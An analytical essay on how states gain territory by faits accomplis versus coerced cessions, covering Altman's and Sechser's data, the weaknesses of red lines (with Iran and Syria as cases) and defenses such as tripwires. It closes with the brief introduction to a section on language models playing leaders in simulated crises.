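Altman's figures exist in two versions, a published article covering 1918 to 2016 and an earlier manuscript that stops at 2015. The article has seven more grabs and one more cession. Its most recent grab is Crimea in 2014, so the extra grabs don't come from the added year, and Altman must have revised the list. The manuscript has the details on what happened after the grabs, so both versions are useful as long as no ratio combines numbers from the two.

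| Version | What it counts | Land grabs | Coerced cessions | Grabs per cession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article, 1918–2016 | All | 112 | 13 | 8.6 |
| Article | Without retaliatory grabs | 84 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Article | 1918–1944 (by subtraction) | 30 | 11 | 2.7 |
| Article | From 1945 | 82 | 2 | 41 |
| Manuscript, 1918–2015 | All | 105 | 12 | 8.8 |
| Manuscript | Without retaliatory grabs | 77 | 12 | 6.4 |
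| Manuscript | Held when the dispute ended | 52 | 12 | 4.3 |
| Manuscript | Held for ten years without a break | 42 | 4 | 10.5 |

The rows without retaliatory grabs are the fairest starting point for comparing gains, and they still favor seizing by more than six to one. The rows on who held the land afterward are a harder test, because a state that takes an island and loses it a month later has gained very little. About half of all grabs in the manuscript lasted until the end of the dispute. That figure understates how often land changed hands for good, since a grab and the counter-grab that reverses it can't both last. It also combines challengers who kept their gains with defenders who got their land back.

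Cessions are less durable. The challenger held the land at the end of the dispute in all 12 cases, but kept it for ten unbroken years in only four. Most of the cessions came shortly before or during the Second World War, which overturned many recently redrawn borders. The Soviet Union, for example, obtained Bessarabia from Romania by ultimatum in 1940, lost it the next year and retook it in 1944.

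Seizing land is also dangerous. Of the 77 initial grabs in the manuscript, 28 (more than one in three) led to war. Most did not, but the data do not show that small seizures are safe. The manuscript also counts 28 retaliatory grabs, but the matching numbers are a coincidence.

### Gains are not attempts

Altman's list of cessions includes a threat only if the target gave up land, so we can't judge how well threats work from its record of 12 successes out of 12 at the end of the dispute. The list of grabs includes any case in which troops took the ground, even if they lost it a week later.

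Altman's count shows that states more often gain land by seizing it than by threatening. To say that they also try to seize it more often, or that seizing works better, we need a count of threats that includes the failures. The twelve cessions could have come from 15 threats, which would mean that states rarely demand territory but usually get it when they do, or from 1,500, which would mean that they demand it constantly and almost always fail.

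*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 episodes in which a state explicitly demanded that another change the existing situation in some material way, and threatened military force if it refused. The political scientist Todd Sechser had to build this list because the two datasets that scholars use most for conflicts short of war do not separate threats that demand a change from threats that forbid one. They also include many events in which nobody demanded anything, such as shooting between border guards.

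Sechser excludes faits accomplis, which makes his data a good counterpart to Altman's. He leaves out the 1996 dispute over Imia, an Aegean islet that Turkey calls Kardak, where Greeks and Turks took turns planting flags and each side warned the other to drop its claim. The flags came before the demands, and the other side could comply by doing nothing, so he regards such warnings as deterrent. He also leaves out the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, because the Soviets made no compellent threat and hoped to finish the launch sites before the Americans noticed them.

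Targets complied in full with 87 of the 210 threats, or 41.4 per cent, which may be more often than readers would expect from Altman's table. But only 123 of the episodes included a territorial demand, and Sechser does not report a separate success rate for those.

As a rough comparison, the manuscript has 73 initial land grabs through 2001, when Sechser's data stop, or 100 including retaliatory ones. Both numbers are below 123, so states do not seem to seize land more often than they make threats about it, and may well seize it less often. The difference in gains comes mostly from what happens after the attempt.

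If territorial threats had worked at the average rate, about 51 would have succeeded completely. The manuscript has 12 cessions, over a longer period. Part of this gap arises because Sechser treats demands for a rival to withdraw its forces from a disputed area as territorial, and a rival can do that without ceding anything. When the United States demanded in 1990 that Iraq leave Kuwait, it was trying to reverse a conquest and wanted no land for itself. Some of the 123 threats therefore came from defenders trying to undo a seizure, which is the harder task that a fait accompli leaves them with.

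The rest of the gap probably reflects a low success rate. If all 123 threats had been attempts to gain land, the 12 cessions would mean that about one in ten succeeded, whereas about half of land grabs lasted to the end of the dispute. The true rate for threats must be higher, because many of the 123 had other aims. Sechser also records a new episode each time a challenger makes a new threat of force, so a state that gets what it wants on the third try is counted as having one success and two failures.

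Even with exact success rates, a particular government would not know which method to choose, because governments pick the method to suit the target. A state can take an unguarded reef by sending a landing party. The Sudetenland was populous and fortified, and seizing it would have required Germany to attack the Czechoslovak army where it was strongest. If challengers use threats mainly for gains that are too big or too well defended to seize, threats will fail more often even if they are the better choice in those cases.

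### Why threats win so little land

Altman offers four explanations for why coerced cessions are rare: weak signals, surprise, screening and calling the bluff. Most cases probably involve more than one.

The first problem with threats is that they are weak signals. A government that demands a province has to convince its neighbor that it would fight for it, but a bluffing government would use the same words. In a fait accompli, as Altman notes, the challenger needs no credibility to make the gain, although credibility helps it keep what it has taken.

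In Sechser's data, challengers who followed a threat with a visible mobilization or military maneuvers succeeded half the time, in 81 of 162 cases. Those who did neither succeeded in only 6 of 48. This suggests that words alone achieve very little, though it does not prove that the military moves made the difference, since governments are more likely to move troops over things they care about.

A challenger that strengthens its signals loses the advantage of surprise. Massing troops on a border makes a demand more believable but also lets the defender see where to send reinforcements. An Argentine ultimatum in March 1982 would have given Britain time to reinforce the Falklands. Altman warns that China could take islands in the Spratlys without firing a shot if a rival's garrison had temporarily left because of severe weather, an opportunity that no threat could exploit. The loss of surprise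 is also one reason a challenger and a defender may fail to agree on a transfer that would suit both.

Screening means sorting opponents by making them choose. A challenger often doesn't know whether the defender would fight for a particular reef. Demanding the reef is a poor way to find out, because refusing has no consequences until the challenger acts, so a defender who would never fight can refuse as firmly as one who would. Seizing the reef shows which kind of defender the challenger faces, since only one who cares enough about the reef will try to take it back.

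Suppose, for illustration, that seven in ten defenders would give up the reef rather than fight for it, but all ten would refuse to sign it away, hoping the challenger was bluffing. Demands alone would gain the challenger nothing, while landing troops would win the reef in seven cases and start a fight in three. Seizing territory reveals which defenders will fight, but it is risky and plausibly led to many of the wars in Altman's data.

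The fourth explanation is that a seizure forces the defender, rather than the challenger, to choose between starting a war and backing down in public. When a challenger makes a demand, the defender can call its bluff by carrying on as before, as the Western governments did with Khrushchev's deadlines over Berlin. The challenger must then make that choice.

Stronger challengers do not seem to make more successful threats. In Sechser's data, challengers that spent more on their armed forces than their targets did succeeded with 36 per cent of their threats, while those that spent less succeeded with 60 per cent. Nuclear states threatening states without nuclear weapons succeeded in only 6 of 33 cases. These are simple correlations, and strong states may make more ambitious demands, but the figures count against the idea that threats fail because challengers can't do enough damage.

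Sechser has argued elsewhere that a strong challenger gives its target more reason to worry about its reputation, and so to stand firm. He also cites Barry Posen's argument that giving in to a compellent threat invites further predation. Fear of later losses also gives defenders a reason to resist seizures, as it does in Maass's model of salami tactics. But to act on that fear, a government facing a demand only has to refuse it, while one facing a seizure has to send soldiers.

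### Where the count might mislead

Altman chose territory because it is the best single issue on which to compare the two methods. But territory also favors seizing, because soldiers can occupy land in a way they can't occupy a trade policy. Of Sechser's threats, 99 involved changes of policy, 23 involved removing or replacing particular officials, and 15 demanded reparations. In most such disputes the challenger needs the target to do something, which is why the Soviet Union could close the roads to Berlin by itself but could not cancel the plans for a West German state. A count of territorial gains therefore doesn't show that states get most of what they want by seizing it.

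The count also gives every gain the same weight, so an empty islet counts as much as the Sudetenland, where about three million people lived. Since faits accomplis only work for limited gains, the typical seizure is small. Measured by population, coerced cessions would look more significant than the count of 13 cessions against 112 seizures suggests, at least for the years before 1945.

A more serious objection is that the most effective threats may leave no record. A weak state may give up a valley because its neighbor threatened it in private, or because everybody knows what would happen if it refused. Altman counts only publicly declared threats, so he would miss both cases. Sechser also requires an explicit demand, though he thinks silent threats are a bigger problem for studies of deterrence. A government can understand "do not invade" without being told, but it can't so easily guess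 which valley it is supposed to hand over and where the new border would run.

Another reason to doubt that silent threats would change the result is that a transfer of territory is usually public even when the threat behind it is secret. The border moves, and officials, settlers and mapmakers find out. Altman's list would have to be missing 80 cessions made under threat since 1945 for their total to match the 82 grabs in that period. Some are probably missing, but 80 seems too many.

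Altman must have missed some seizures too, which makes the count of them too low. A patrol that occupies an empty ridge without a fight may not make the news, especially if the neighbor is too embarrassed to complain. In Georgia, Russian forces moved border fences by night, and other armies have surely done similar things in places with fewer journalists. We can't say how large either error is, but the two bias the ratio in opposite directions.

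The two methods are sometimes hard to separate. Judged by the treaty alone, Spain's transfer of Florida in 1819 was a cession, but the United States had already seized much of the territory.

The cessions cluster in the years 1937 to 1940, when Germany and the Soviet Union were redrawing the borders of eastern Europe and smaller states joined in. Sechser's data also show more threats in 1935–39 than in any other five-year period. A dozen cessions is already a small sample, and if many of them belong to a single European crisis, they provide even less independent evidence.

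The cluster also shows that the ratio varies over time. States made fewer than three grabs for every cession under threat before 1945, and have made 41 for every cession since. Governments in the late 1930s had good reason to believe that Hitler would fight, and several gave way. After 1945, few challengers could threaten a major war so convincingly. Defenders had also seen Czechoslovakia lose its fortified borderland to a threat in 1938 and the rest of its Czech lands to German troops less than six months later.

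### Has conquest declined?

The same data are relevant to an older explanation of why borders have become more stable. Many scholars, including Mark Zacher in a 2001 article, have credited a territorial integrity norm, a shared expectation among governments that nobody may change borders by force. In this account, conquest fell sharply after 1945 and had nearly ended by 1975.

In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman finds that attempts to conquer entire states became rare, but attempts to take parts of states stayed far more common than earlier studies had recognized. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory, whereas now they more often seize a small area and then try to avoid a war. They have increasingly chosen places with few people and no garrison.

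Counts published in 2017 work out to about 1.1 land grabs a year both from 1918 to 1944 and from 1945 to 2016. Faits accomplis did come to account for a larger share of the land that states gained by seizure or threat, but only because coerced cessions almost stopped. An article in The National Interest described the same figures as showing that faits accomplis are on the rise. There are now about three times as many states as in the 1920s, so the average state seizes land much less often than it did then. Those who believe in a norm against seizing land can cite this decline.

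Altman finds that large seizures of territory became rarer, but seizures of small, thinly populated, undefended places did not. This is his main argument against the norm, because small seizures should also have declined if governments had come to regard taking territory as illegitimate. He infers that states hold back because they are averse to aggression that is likely to cause war, and that the change in conquest is a result of the decline of war, not its cause.

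The Economist, writing after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, takes the more traditional view that conquest has all but disappeared, apart from Vladimir Putin's efforts and clashes over uninhabited border areas or small islands. It does not think this happened by chance. Those clashes make up much of what Altman counts, so he and the magazine disagree less about the facts than about whether such clashes are a leftover or the main form that conquest now takes.

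Island grabs have led to war far less often than land grabs in general, so it is tempting to set them aside. Altman counts 36 since 1918, or 28 without repeats, and only the one in the Falklands led to war. He adds that in the past century no third party fired a shot to defend the victim of an island grab. By contrast, a large coalition fought for Kuwait.

That contrast is evidence against a norm that protects every acre, but it is consistent with a weaker one. Governments may sincerely object to all conquest and still punish it only when the loss is large enough to justify the effort. A challenger who understood this would look for places too small for outsiders to fight over, as Altman's challengers do. His evidence can't easily distinguish a norm that governments enforce only against large violations from a simple wish to avoid war, and the two have much the same effect on a state that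 owns a remote island.

### Who decides to take the land?

Much of the newer research casts doubt on this comparison's starting assumption that the challenging government wants a piece of land and looks for the best way to get it. Many seized places are worth so little that it is hard to see why anyone would risk a war for them.

Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that neither the material value of disputed territories nor the ethnicity of their inhabitants can explain most conquest attempts since 1945. They propose instead that the people responsible often want to be seen taking the land. Military officers seize small areas in the hope of promotion or political office, especially where the armed forces have a lot of political power.

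Kargil fits this theory fairly well. A small group of Pakistani generals planned the operation, and one of them, the army chief Pervez Musharraf, overthrew the prime minister a few months after the withdrawal. But career ambition could explain almost any officer's decision to advance, and Musharraf took power after the operation had failed, so the case illustrates the theory but is weak evidence for it.

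Civilian leaders and juntas can have similar motives. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a dissertation whose cases include the Falklands, finds in statistical tests that growing unrest at home makes land grabs more likely. It also finds that rulers in serious danger of losing power, and unsure how the other side will respond, make worse choices about what to seize and run a higher risk of escalation.

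Such motives are another reason, besides Altman's four, why coerced cessions are so rare. A threat is a poor substitute for a seizure if the purpose is to be seen seizing something. A colonel on a disputed border can move his men to the next ridge, but he can't issue an ultimatum on behalf of his country, and he would get little of the credit if the foreign ministry obtained the ridge by negotiation. Some of the imbalance between grabs and cessions may therefore have more to do with who was in a position to act than with which method works better.

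Leaders sometimes don't know that their forces are about to take territory. Anderson (2024), in *Inadvertent Expansion*, finds that nearly a quarter of great powers' territorial acquisitions since the nineteenth century began without their leaders' authorization. He calls these acquisitions "coercive" in a broad sense that includes the use of force. Agents far from the capital acquire the territory first, and the leaders then decide whether to keep it. Anderson traces the first step to a principal-agent problem, in which leaders have limited control over the people who act for them.

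One of his cases is Florida, where President Madison disavowed George Mathews but did not make Mathews's men give up what they had taken. Another is Manchuria, where Japanese army officers staged an explosion on a railway in 1931 and used it as an excuse to overrun the region. The government in Tokyo had not ordered the conquest, but it accepted the result.

Acts like these present the officers' own government, as well as the rival state, with a fait accompli, because the government must then either keep the gain or disown it. Anderson finds that leaders are more likely to keep the territory when they think the geopolitical risks are low. If that is right, a weak response from the defender may persuade a hesitant government to keep land it never decided to take.

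Anderson's figure covers only great powers and includes the colonial era, when a message to the capital could take weeks, so it can't be applied to Altman's land grabs. Better communications have presumably made outright surprises rarer. But Altman has moved in a similar direction. He now attributes many seizures to image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*. The book draws on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, a broader category than the land grabs he counted in 2017, so this total isn't comparable with the 13 cessions.

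The book also argues that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945. This is easier to understand if the people giving the orders were not mainly weighing the land's value against the risk of a fight. An officer who hopes for promotion, or a ruler who fears a coup, may accept a risk that would make no sense for the country as a whole. By 2018, nuclear powers had fought each other twice, over Damansky Island and at Kargil, and Altman cites both to explain why faits accomplis matter. He thought then that an American war with Russia or China would most likely start with a small Russian or Chinese seizure that went wrong.

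## Which red lines invite encroachment, and what protects them?

A challenger that wants to avoid war looks for gains that the defender's threats don't clearly cover. In his thesis on red lines and faits accomplis, Altman argues that a red line is especially vulnerable if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. He describes each of these weaknesses as, in essence, a type of gray area.

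### Four weaknesses

A line is arbitrary if nothing important changes where it lies. American officers on the highway to Berlin handled a convoy with 31 passengers differently from one with 30, though the two looked much the same. Salami tactics exploit the weakness of arbitrary lines most directly, because a challenger can go slightly past one and the defender then struggles to explain why this step deserves a response when the last one did not.

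If a line is imprecise, the two sides can't tell exactly where it lies. In the 1960s Israel promised that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. When American officials asked in 1968 what the word meant, the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested that a country had introduced a weapon only if it had tested or announced it. On that reading, Israel could build a bomb without breaking its promise.

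An incomplete red line leaves the challenger another route to the same gain. In the 1970s, the United States pressed France hard to cancel the sale of a plant that would have let Pakistan extract plutonium for bombs. France agreed in 1978, but by then Pakistan was also building centrifuges to enrich uranium, which can also fuel a bomb.

A line is unverifiable if the defender can't tell, or can't prove, that someone has crossed it. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive weapons in Cuba. Soviet ships were already secretly carrying missiles there, and the United States had no proof until a spy plane photographed the launch sites in October.

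Many lines have several of these weaknesses to some degree. The Soviets also claimed that the missiles in Cuba were defensive, which exploited the vagueness of the word "offensive". But a line's weakness doesn't prove that a challenger crossed it for that reason, since some challengers want something badly enough to cross any line.

### Two-thirds of land grabs

To see whether challengers favor weak lines, Altman checked his data on land grabs for geographical gray areas, which he defined as islands located awkwardly between the core territories of two states and places where the border was ambiguous. Two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted these areas. Islands account for about a third of the grabs in his later counts, so ambiguous borders probably make up at least half of the gray areas.

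The two-thirds figure doesn't show that challengers seek out gray areas, because they would produce the same result by choosing at random if two-thirds of all disputed places were gray areas. Altman's definition of a land grab also almost guarantees some ambiguity, since it requires that the seized territory be disputed. His argument that challengers who seize gray areas are more likely to make a gain without provoking war is more informative, because it compares some land grabs with others. But a gray area is often a small island with few people on it, so the defender may let it go because it is worth little, not because its status is ambiguous.

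Repeated peacetime seizures of one state's land by another are much rarer than single seizures. Altman's data contain only a handful of cases, including Germany in the 1930s, India and China around 1959–62, and the rival claimants in the Spratly Islands. Most challengers seem to find one gray area, take it and stop.

### Conspicuous boundaries

Schelling thought that limits hold best at boundaries everybody can recognize. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he imagines two enemies trying to agree on a limited use of nuclear weapons. If ten are acceptable, why not eleven, or twenty? If one side may bomb airfields, why not bridges? Once they allow one exceptional target, it is easier to find a second that is nearly as compelling. A rule against any nuclear weapons avoids these questions, and Schelling saw in such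 all-or-none distinctions "a simplicity, a kind of virginity". He made a similar point about national borders and rivers. The Yalu, a river that also forms the border between Manchuria and North Korea, was doubly distinctive as a limit in the Korean War.

Conspicuous boundaries help because two enemies can settle on the same one without discussing it. Crossing one, even slightly, also signals that more advances may follow, which moving from one unmarked ridge to the next does not. An army that crosses the Yalu by a mile has ignored the only obvious place to stop, so its opponent can't guess where it will stop next. In terms of Maass's model, the crossing raises xR, the further losses the defender expects, and so makes retaliation worthwhile even if the mile itself is worthless.

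The line between shooting and not shooting is one of these boundaries. Both sides in Berlin respected it for 15 years while constantly disputing most of the smaller rules about papers and inspections.

Defenders don't always have a conspicuous boundary where they need one. No river divides the Spratlys, and many reefs there look alike. A challenger that knows which boundary the defender would fight for also knows how much it can do on the other side. For this reason, the East Germans kept their barbed wire on their own side of Berlin's sector boundary in August 1961.

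### Precise or vague?

If a defender states exactly where its line is, a challenger can safely do everything short of it. If the defender stays vague, the challenger has to guess, and may be more careful or may probe to find out. Whether the defender should be exact or vague depends on the size of the penalty and how much the challenger stands to lose by probing.

Suppose a challenger can advance along a scale from 0 to 10, gaining one point for each step, but suffers a single penalty of 20 points if it crosses the defender's line at 6. If the challenger knows where the line is, it stops at 6. If it knows only that the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 10, each step beyond 2 adds a one-in-eight chance of the penalty. That is an average loss of 2.5 points for a gain of 1, so the challenger stops at 2, and the defender loses much less ground than if it had made the line clear.

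With a penalty of 5, the result reverses. Each step beyond 2 adds an average loss of only about 0.6, so a challenger facing a vague line goes to 10. A challenger facing a precise line still stops at 6, because going to 10 would leave it with 10 − 5 = 5.

The severe penalty in the first case also has to be believable for small trespasses. Otherwise, the challenger will learn roughly where the line is from a few deniable probes and can go right up to it, as if the defender had published its location.

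Governments often have other reasons to be vague. A government that has not committed itself can ignore a minor violation without losing face. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, warn that an adversary can ignore a declared line, leaving the United States to carry out its threat or back down, but they don't recommend giving up red lines. Precise lines can also mislead by what they leave out. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defensive perimeter in the Pacific that excluded South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, although historians doubt that his speech had much to do with it.

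### Iran's uranium

Iran's nuclear program shows how hard it is to hold a line on a continuous scale. The computing thresholds in some AI rules have the same problem. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by removing uranium-238, which makes up nearly all the rest. Most power reactors need uranium with between 3 and 5 per cent uranium-235, and bombs usually use about 90 per cent.

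| Uranium-235 | Uranium-238 remaining for each kilogram of uranium-235 | Share of the work needed for 90 per cent | When Iran reached this level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 per cent | 140 kg | none | natural uranium |
| 3.67 per cent | 26 kg | about 60 per cent | 2006, roughly |
| 20 per cent | 4 kg | about 90 per cent | 2010 |
| 60 per cent | 0.7 kg | about 97 per cent | 2021 |
| 90 per cent | 0.1 kg | all of it | not known to have done so before the 2025 strikes |

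(The third column uses the standard formula for enrichment effort and assumes that the plants discard uranium at 0.3 per cent.) A country that has enriched uranium to 20 per cent has already done about nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade, even though 20 per cent looks far from it. No step along the way is as conspicuous as crossing a river or testing a first bomb, and by the time of a test the country would already have the bomb that the line was supposed to prevent.

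Western leaders disagreed about which stage of Iran's nuclear program to forbid. President Obama drew the line at a nuclear weapon, while Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew it at nuclear weapons *capability*. Hymans and Gratias trace the difference to Netanyahu's implicit assumption that having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb is essentially equivalent to having a bomb.

At the United Nations in September 2012, Netanyahu drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb. In practice, it meant that Iran must not accumulate one bomb's worth of uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent. Iran stayed below that amount, partly by converting some of its stock into powder for reactor fuel, but it kept installing centrifuges that would let it cross the line faster if it chose to. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, observed in an analysis that Iran had expanded its program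 carefully while avoiding full-blown conflict. It called for several red lines, because Iran could make its final move in secret as well as at its declared sites.

The 2015 nuclear deal dealt with this incompleteness by limiting Iran's enrichment level, stockpile and centrifuges together. Brewer and Nephew (2019) explain in *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* that under these limits Iran would need a year to produce enough material for a bomb. This "breakout time" measured cumulative change, since Iran could shorten it by breaking any of the limits.

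The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. In May 2019 Iran announced that it would stop observing some of the restrictions, and over the following months it exceeded one limit after another, announcing each step and calling it reversible. It called the steps a response to the American withdrawal, so each side could regard the other as the challenger. According to *The New Red Line on Iran Will Fail* (Nephew, 2019), by June the Trump administration had quietly adopted its first real red line on the program, that any reduction in the one-year breakout time was unacceptable. The line was precise in principle, but nobody could measure breakout time to within a few weeks, and few people would have supported a war to stop it falling from twelve months to eleven.

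Other proposals fared no better. Early in 2021, The National Interest's *Red Lines Can Help Address Iran’s Nuclear Escalation* suggested that European governments threaten to restore United Nations sanctions to deter Iran's next large advance, such as enrichment to 60 per cent. Iran began enriching to that level in April, after an explosion at its main enrichment plant that it blamed on Israel. By December, Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, estimated that the breakout time was probably as little as a month. They thought Iran would still need a year or two to produce a weapon that a missile could carry, but that work would be much harder to detect because inspectors did not track it. A defender who waited for a less ambiguous violation might therefore not detect it.

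The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that constantly shifting lines erode the credibility of the governments that set them. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, objects instead that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused unduly on finding the line, and that governments prefer tangible indicators to the harder question of what the other side wants. Both criticisms are fair, though a government that refuses to name a line still has to decide how to respond to uranium enrichment at 60 per cent. Noronha (2024), in *Blocking the Breakout*, a paper for an American advocacy group, still urged Washington to identify, declare and enforce a red line.

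By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. War on the Rocks reported that talks with the United States had stumbled over red lines. Israel attacked on 13 June, the day after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

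As far as anyone outside Iran could show, Iran had not built a weapon, so it had not crossed Obama's line. The attackers probably struck more because they had less to fear from retaliation, since Israel had badly weakened Iran's air defenses and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah the year before. Iran had relied on its opponents' reluctance to fight for almost two decades, and it had come close enough to a bomb to alarm them but had none to deter an attack. The strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer account for the enriched uranium, so any new red line on the size of the stockpile would have been harder to verify than the old ones.

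### Syria and the case against red lines

Red lines at conspicuous boundaries also fail if the defender doesn't want to enforce them. On 20 August 2012 President Obama said his calculations would change if he saw "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moving around or being used in Syria's civil war. The distinction between chemical and conventional weapons is about as clear as such distinctions get, but "a whole bunch" left the threshold unclear. Reports of small chemical attacks followed over the next months. In June 2013 the American government concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, and promised the rebels more help.

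On 21 August 2013 a much larger sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Obama prepared to strike, but the British parliament voted against joining him, and he then asked Congress for approval that it seemed unlikely to give. Russia proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons instead. Syria handed over about 1,300 tons of chemicals, so the threat achieved something, though not the result Obama had promised. Syrian forces later attacked with chlorine, a common industrial chemical that was not in the declared stockpile, and used sarin again in 2017.

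In *Putin Has No Red Lines*, an essay about Western fears of Russian escalation over Ukraine, Gould-Davies argues that a state's red lines aren't fixed. What governments say they won't accept, and even what they believe they won't accept, can change quickly as they reconsider the consequences. He also thinks that people who worry about an adversary's red lines consider only the dangers of escalation to themselves and forget the dangers to the adversary. Finally, he argues that this worry invites deception, because a state that sees its opponent holding back has a reason to claim that more and more interests are vital.

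He suggests thinking of Russia as having a range of options at any moment, whose risks and benefits the West can try to influence. He points out that Russia had tried to impose red lines with nuclear threats and failed. In November 2022, for instance, Ukraine liberated the city of Kherson six weeks after Putin had declared the region part of Russia. Colas (2022) had drawn a similar conclusion that summer in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, saying that Western states had crossed many of Russia's proclaimed lines without a response, which implied that Russia lacked the ability or the will to stop them.

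This is a good reason to distrust an adversary's list of forbidden acts, but a weaker reason to assume that the next step is safe. In Gieczewski's model, a defender can tolerate many small increases and still break off later. Western governments mostly increased their military aid in stages, perhaps because they saw the same risk. Gould-Davies argues against treating an opponent's red lines as fixed, but his argument leaves room for drawing one's own. He wants the West to make clear that Russia would certainly face severe consequences if it used nuclear weapons, which is a red line at the boundary Schelling considered the most distinctive of all.

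### Maass's five countermeasures

A defender can make encroachment less attractive instead of improving the line. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass proposes one countermeasure for each of the five conditions in his model. The rows below show what these countermeasures do, each changing only one number in the earlier example, where the challenger could take any slice between 2 and 5 without a response.

| Countermeasure | Change in the example | Slices that go unanswered | Main drawback |
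| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the cost of retaliating | r from 4 to 2.5 | none | a cheap response may be too mild |
| Prevent irreversible gains | v from 0.5 to 0.8 | none | constant surveillance and readiness |
| Raise the cost of seizing | c from 3 to 6 | none | forces and fortifications in many places |
| Stay alert to later slices | xR from 3 to 6 | none | overreaction to isolated incidents |
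| Discourage hopes of further gains | xS from 1 to 0 | 3 to 5 | commitments the defender may regret |

With these numbers, four of the countermeasures would each close the gap on their own. Discouraging the challenger's hopes only narrows it, because the present slice is still worth taking for its own sake. The changes in the table are not equally easy to make, and a real defender would probably combine smaller versions of several.

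*Salami Tactics* puts most weight on denial and varied punishments, because threats to go to war after the fact are hard to believe when the stakes are small. Denial can mean fortifying key points, or detecting an intrusion early enough to stop it before the challenger consolidates control. Maass recommends taking these measures openly unless secrecy is essential, so that they influence the challenger's decision. Colas, citing Altman's research, adds that a vigorous military response during a seizure is often enough to defeat it.

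Denial is expensive because it requires defenses everywhere a challenger might advance. Challengers pick places of marginal importance, and Maass admits that defenders may not want to invest in them. He considers Spanish Florida a better comparison than Cold War Berlin for Russia's western borders and China's disputes at sea. Denial can also alarm the other side, since troops that can defend territory can often seize more of it.

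### Do tripwires work?

A tripwire needs far fewer troops than a full defense because it doesn't have to stop an attack. Altman thinks tripwires are often the best tool against faits accomplis. If even a few soldiers occupy an island, a challenger can no longer take it by walking ashore. It has to shoot, capture or starve them, so the challenger, rather than the defender, must decide whether to start a fight.

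Recent seizures fit this argument. Colas reports that most faits accomplis since 1990, in Altman's data, took place in territory without a garrison. He suggests that troops may deter seizures by threatening to escalate them, or that governments may have stationed troops in the places they value most. If the second explanation is right, challengers avoid those places because the defender cares about them, and sending a platoon to a reef the defender doesn't value would protect it less than the pattern suggests.

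Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that the deaths of a few soldiers don't reliably push a government into a larger war, and that a small tripwire force can't stop an attacker from taking its objective before help arrives. The larger power may then face a fait accompli in which its soldiers are already dead. Survey experiments by Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward also cast doubt on the popular idea that such deaths create an irresistible public demand for war. They found at most a modest increase in Americans' support for intervening. Surveys can't reproduce the days after a real attack, when leaders and newspapers would be telling people what to think, but these results are evidence against an automatic public reaction.

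A challenger can also plan its move to avoid setting off a tripwire. Argentina tried to take the Falklands without killing the garrison, and other challengers could surround a garrison or cut off its supplies.

The two sides of this debate are partly considering different dangers. Reiter and Poast are most persuasive about a large invasion, in which the attacker has already accepted a major war with its victim and a few hundred foreign soldiers add little to the risk. But a small garrison may be enough to deter a challenger who would seize an islet only without bloodshed. The garrison only has to make a bloodless landing impossible, even if nobody believes that its deaths would start a world war. Maass takes a middle position on NATO's 2016 decision to send battalions to Poland and the Baltic states. He thinks the battalions are useful, especially if they strengthen local defenses and don't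 serve merely as tripwires.

Altman acknowledges that placing a tripwire can be a provocation, and even a fait accompli. The Philippine ship aground at Second Thomas Shoal is both a garrison and, from China's point of view, an encroachment. He says the Senkakus, which Japan controls and China claims, are seriously vulnerable because no Japanese troops are stationed there. But he says that sending troops would be risky, and that Japan's opportunity to do so is gradually shrinking as China grows stronger. It is also unclear whose soldiers to send. Local or allied troops may not deter a great power, and the risks and burdens of sending American troops may be too great for the United States to justify.

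### Answering the whole series

A defender that can't keep the challenger out can look for responses it would be willing to carry out. Maass suggests non-military penalties, cyber operations and faits accomplis of the defender's own. For example, Altman thinks that if China seized only the largest of the Senkakus, Japan might occupy the smaller ones, so that it wouldn't have to choose between an assault and a protest. Colas suggests extending the dispute to other issues, and imagines the United States cutting visas for Chinese students in response to Chinese expansion at sea. He calls this speculation and doubts it will ever be policy. It would also hurt students who had nothing to do with the expansion, and a defender that links every dispute to every other may end up in a larger conflict than it wanted.

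If each small violation brings only a small penalty, the challenger may come to accept the penalty and continue. A defender can avoid this by measuring losses from a fixed starting point and increasing the penalty as the total grows. Breakout time provided such a measure for Iran's nuclear program, and counts of ships or hectares could provide one in the South China Sea. The defender has to publish its records as it goes along, or its eventual response to a small violation, such as another buoy, will look disproportionate.

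A limit on total gains also has to trigger a response before the earlier gains become hard to reverse. If the response comes only after the huts have become an airbase, it is too late to recover the reef. In the five-slice example, the defender gains nothing by resisting after three slices if it can save only the last 8. If retaliation also had an even chance of recovering the 12 already lost, the defender would gain 10 on average and lose 4 by retaliating.

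## What do language models do in simulated crises?

The evidence on AI systems is much weaker than the evidence on states, which comes from a century of real seizures and threats. The evidence in this section comes from games in which language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) play national leaders and choose an action each turn. Their choices have no real-world consequences, and researchers decide which actions are possible, how they are rewarded and how the instructions describe the crisis.

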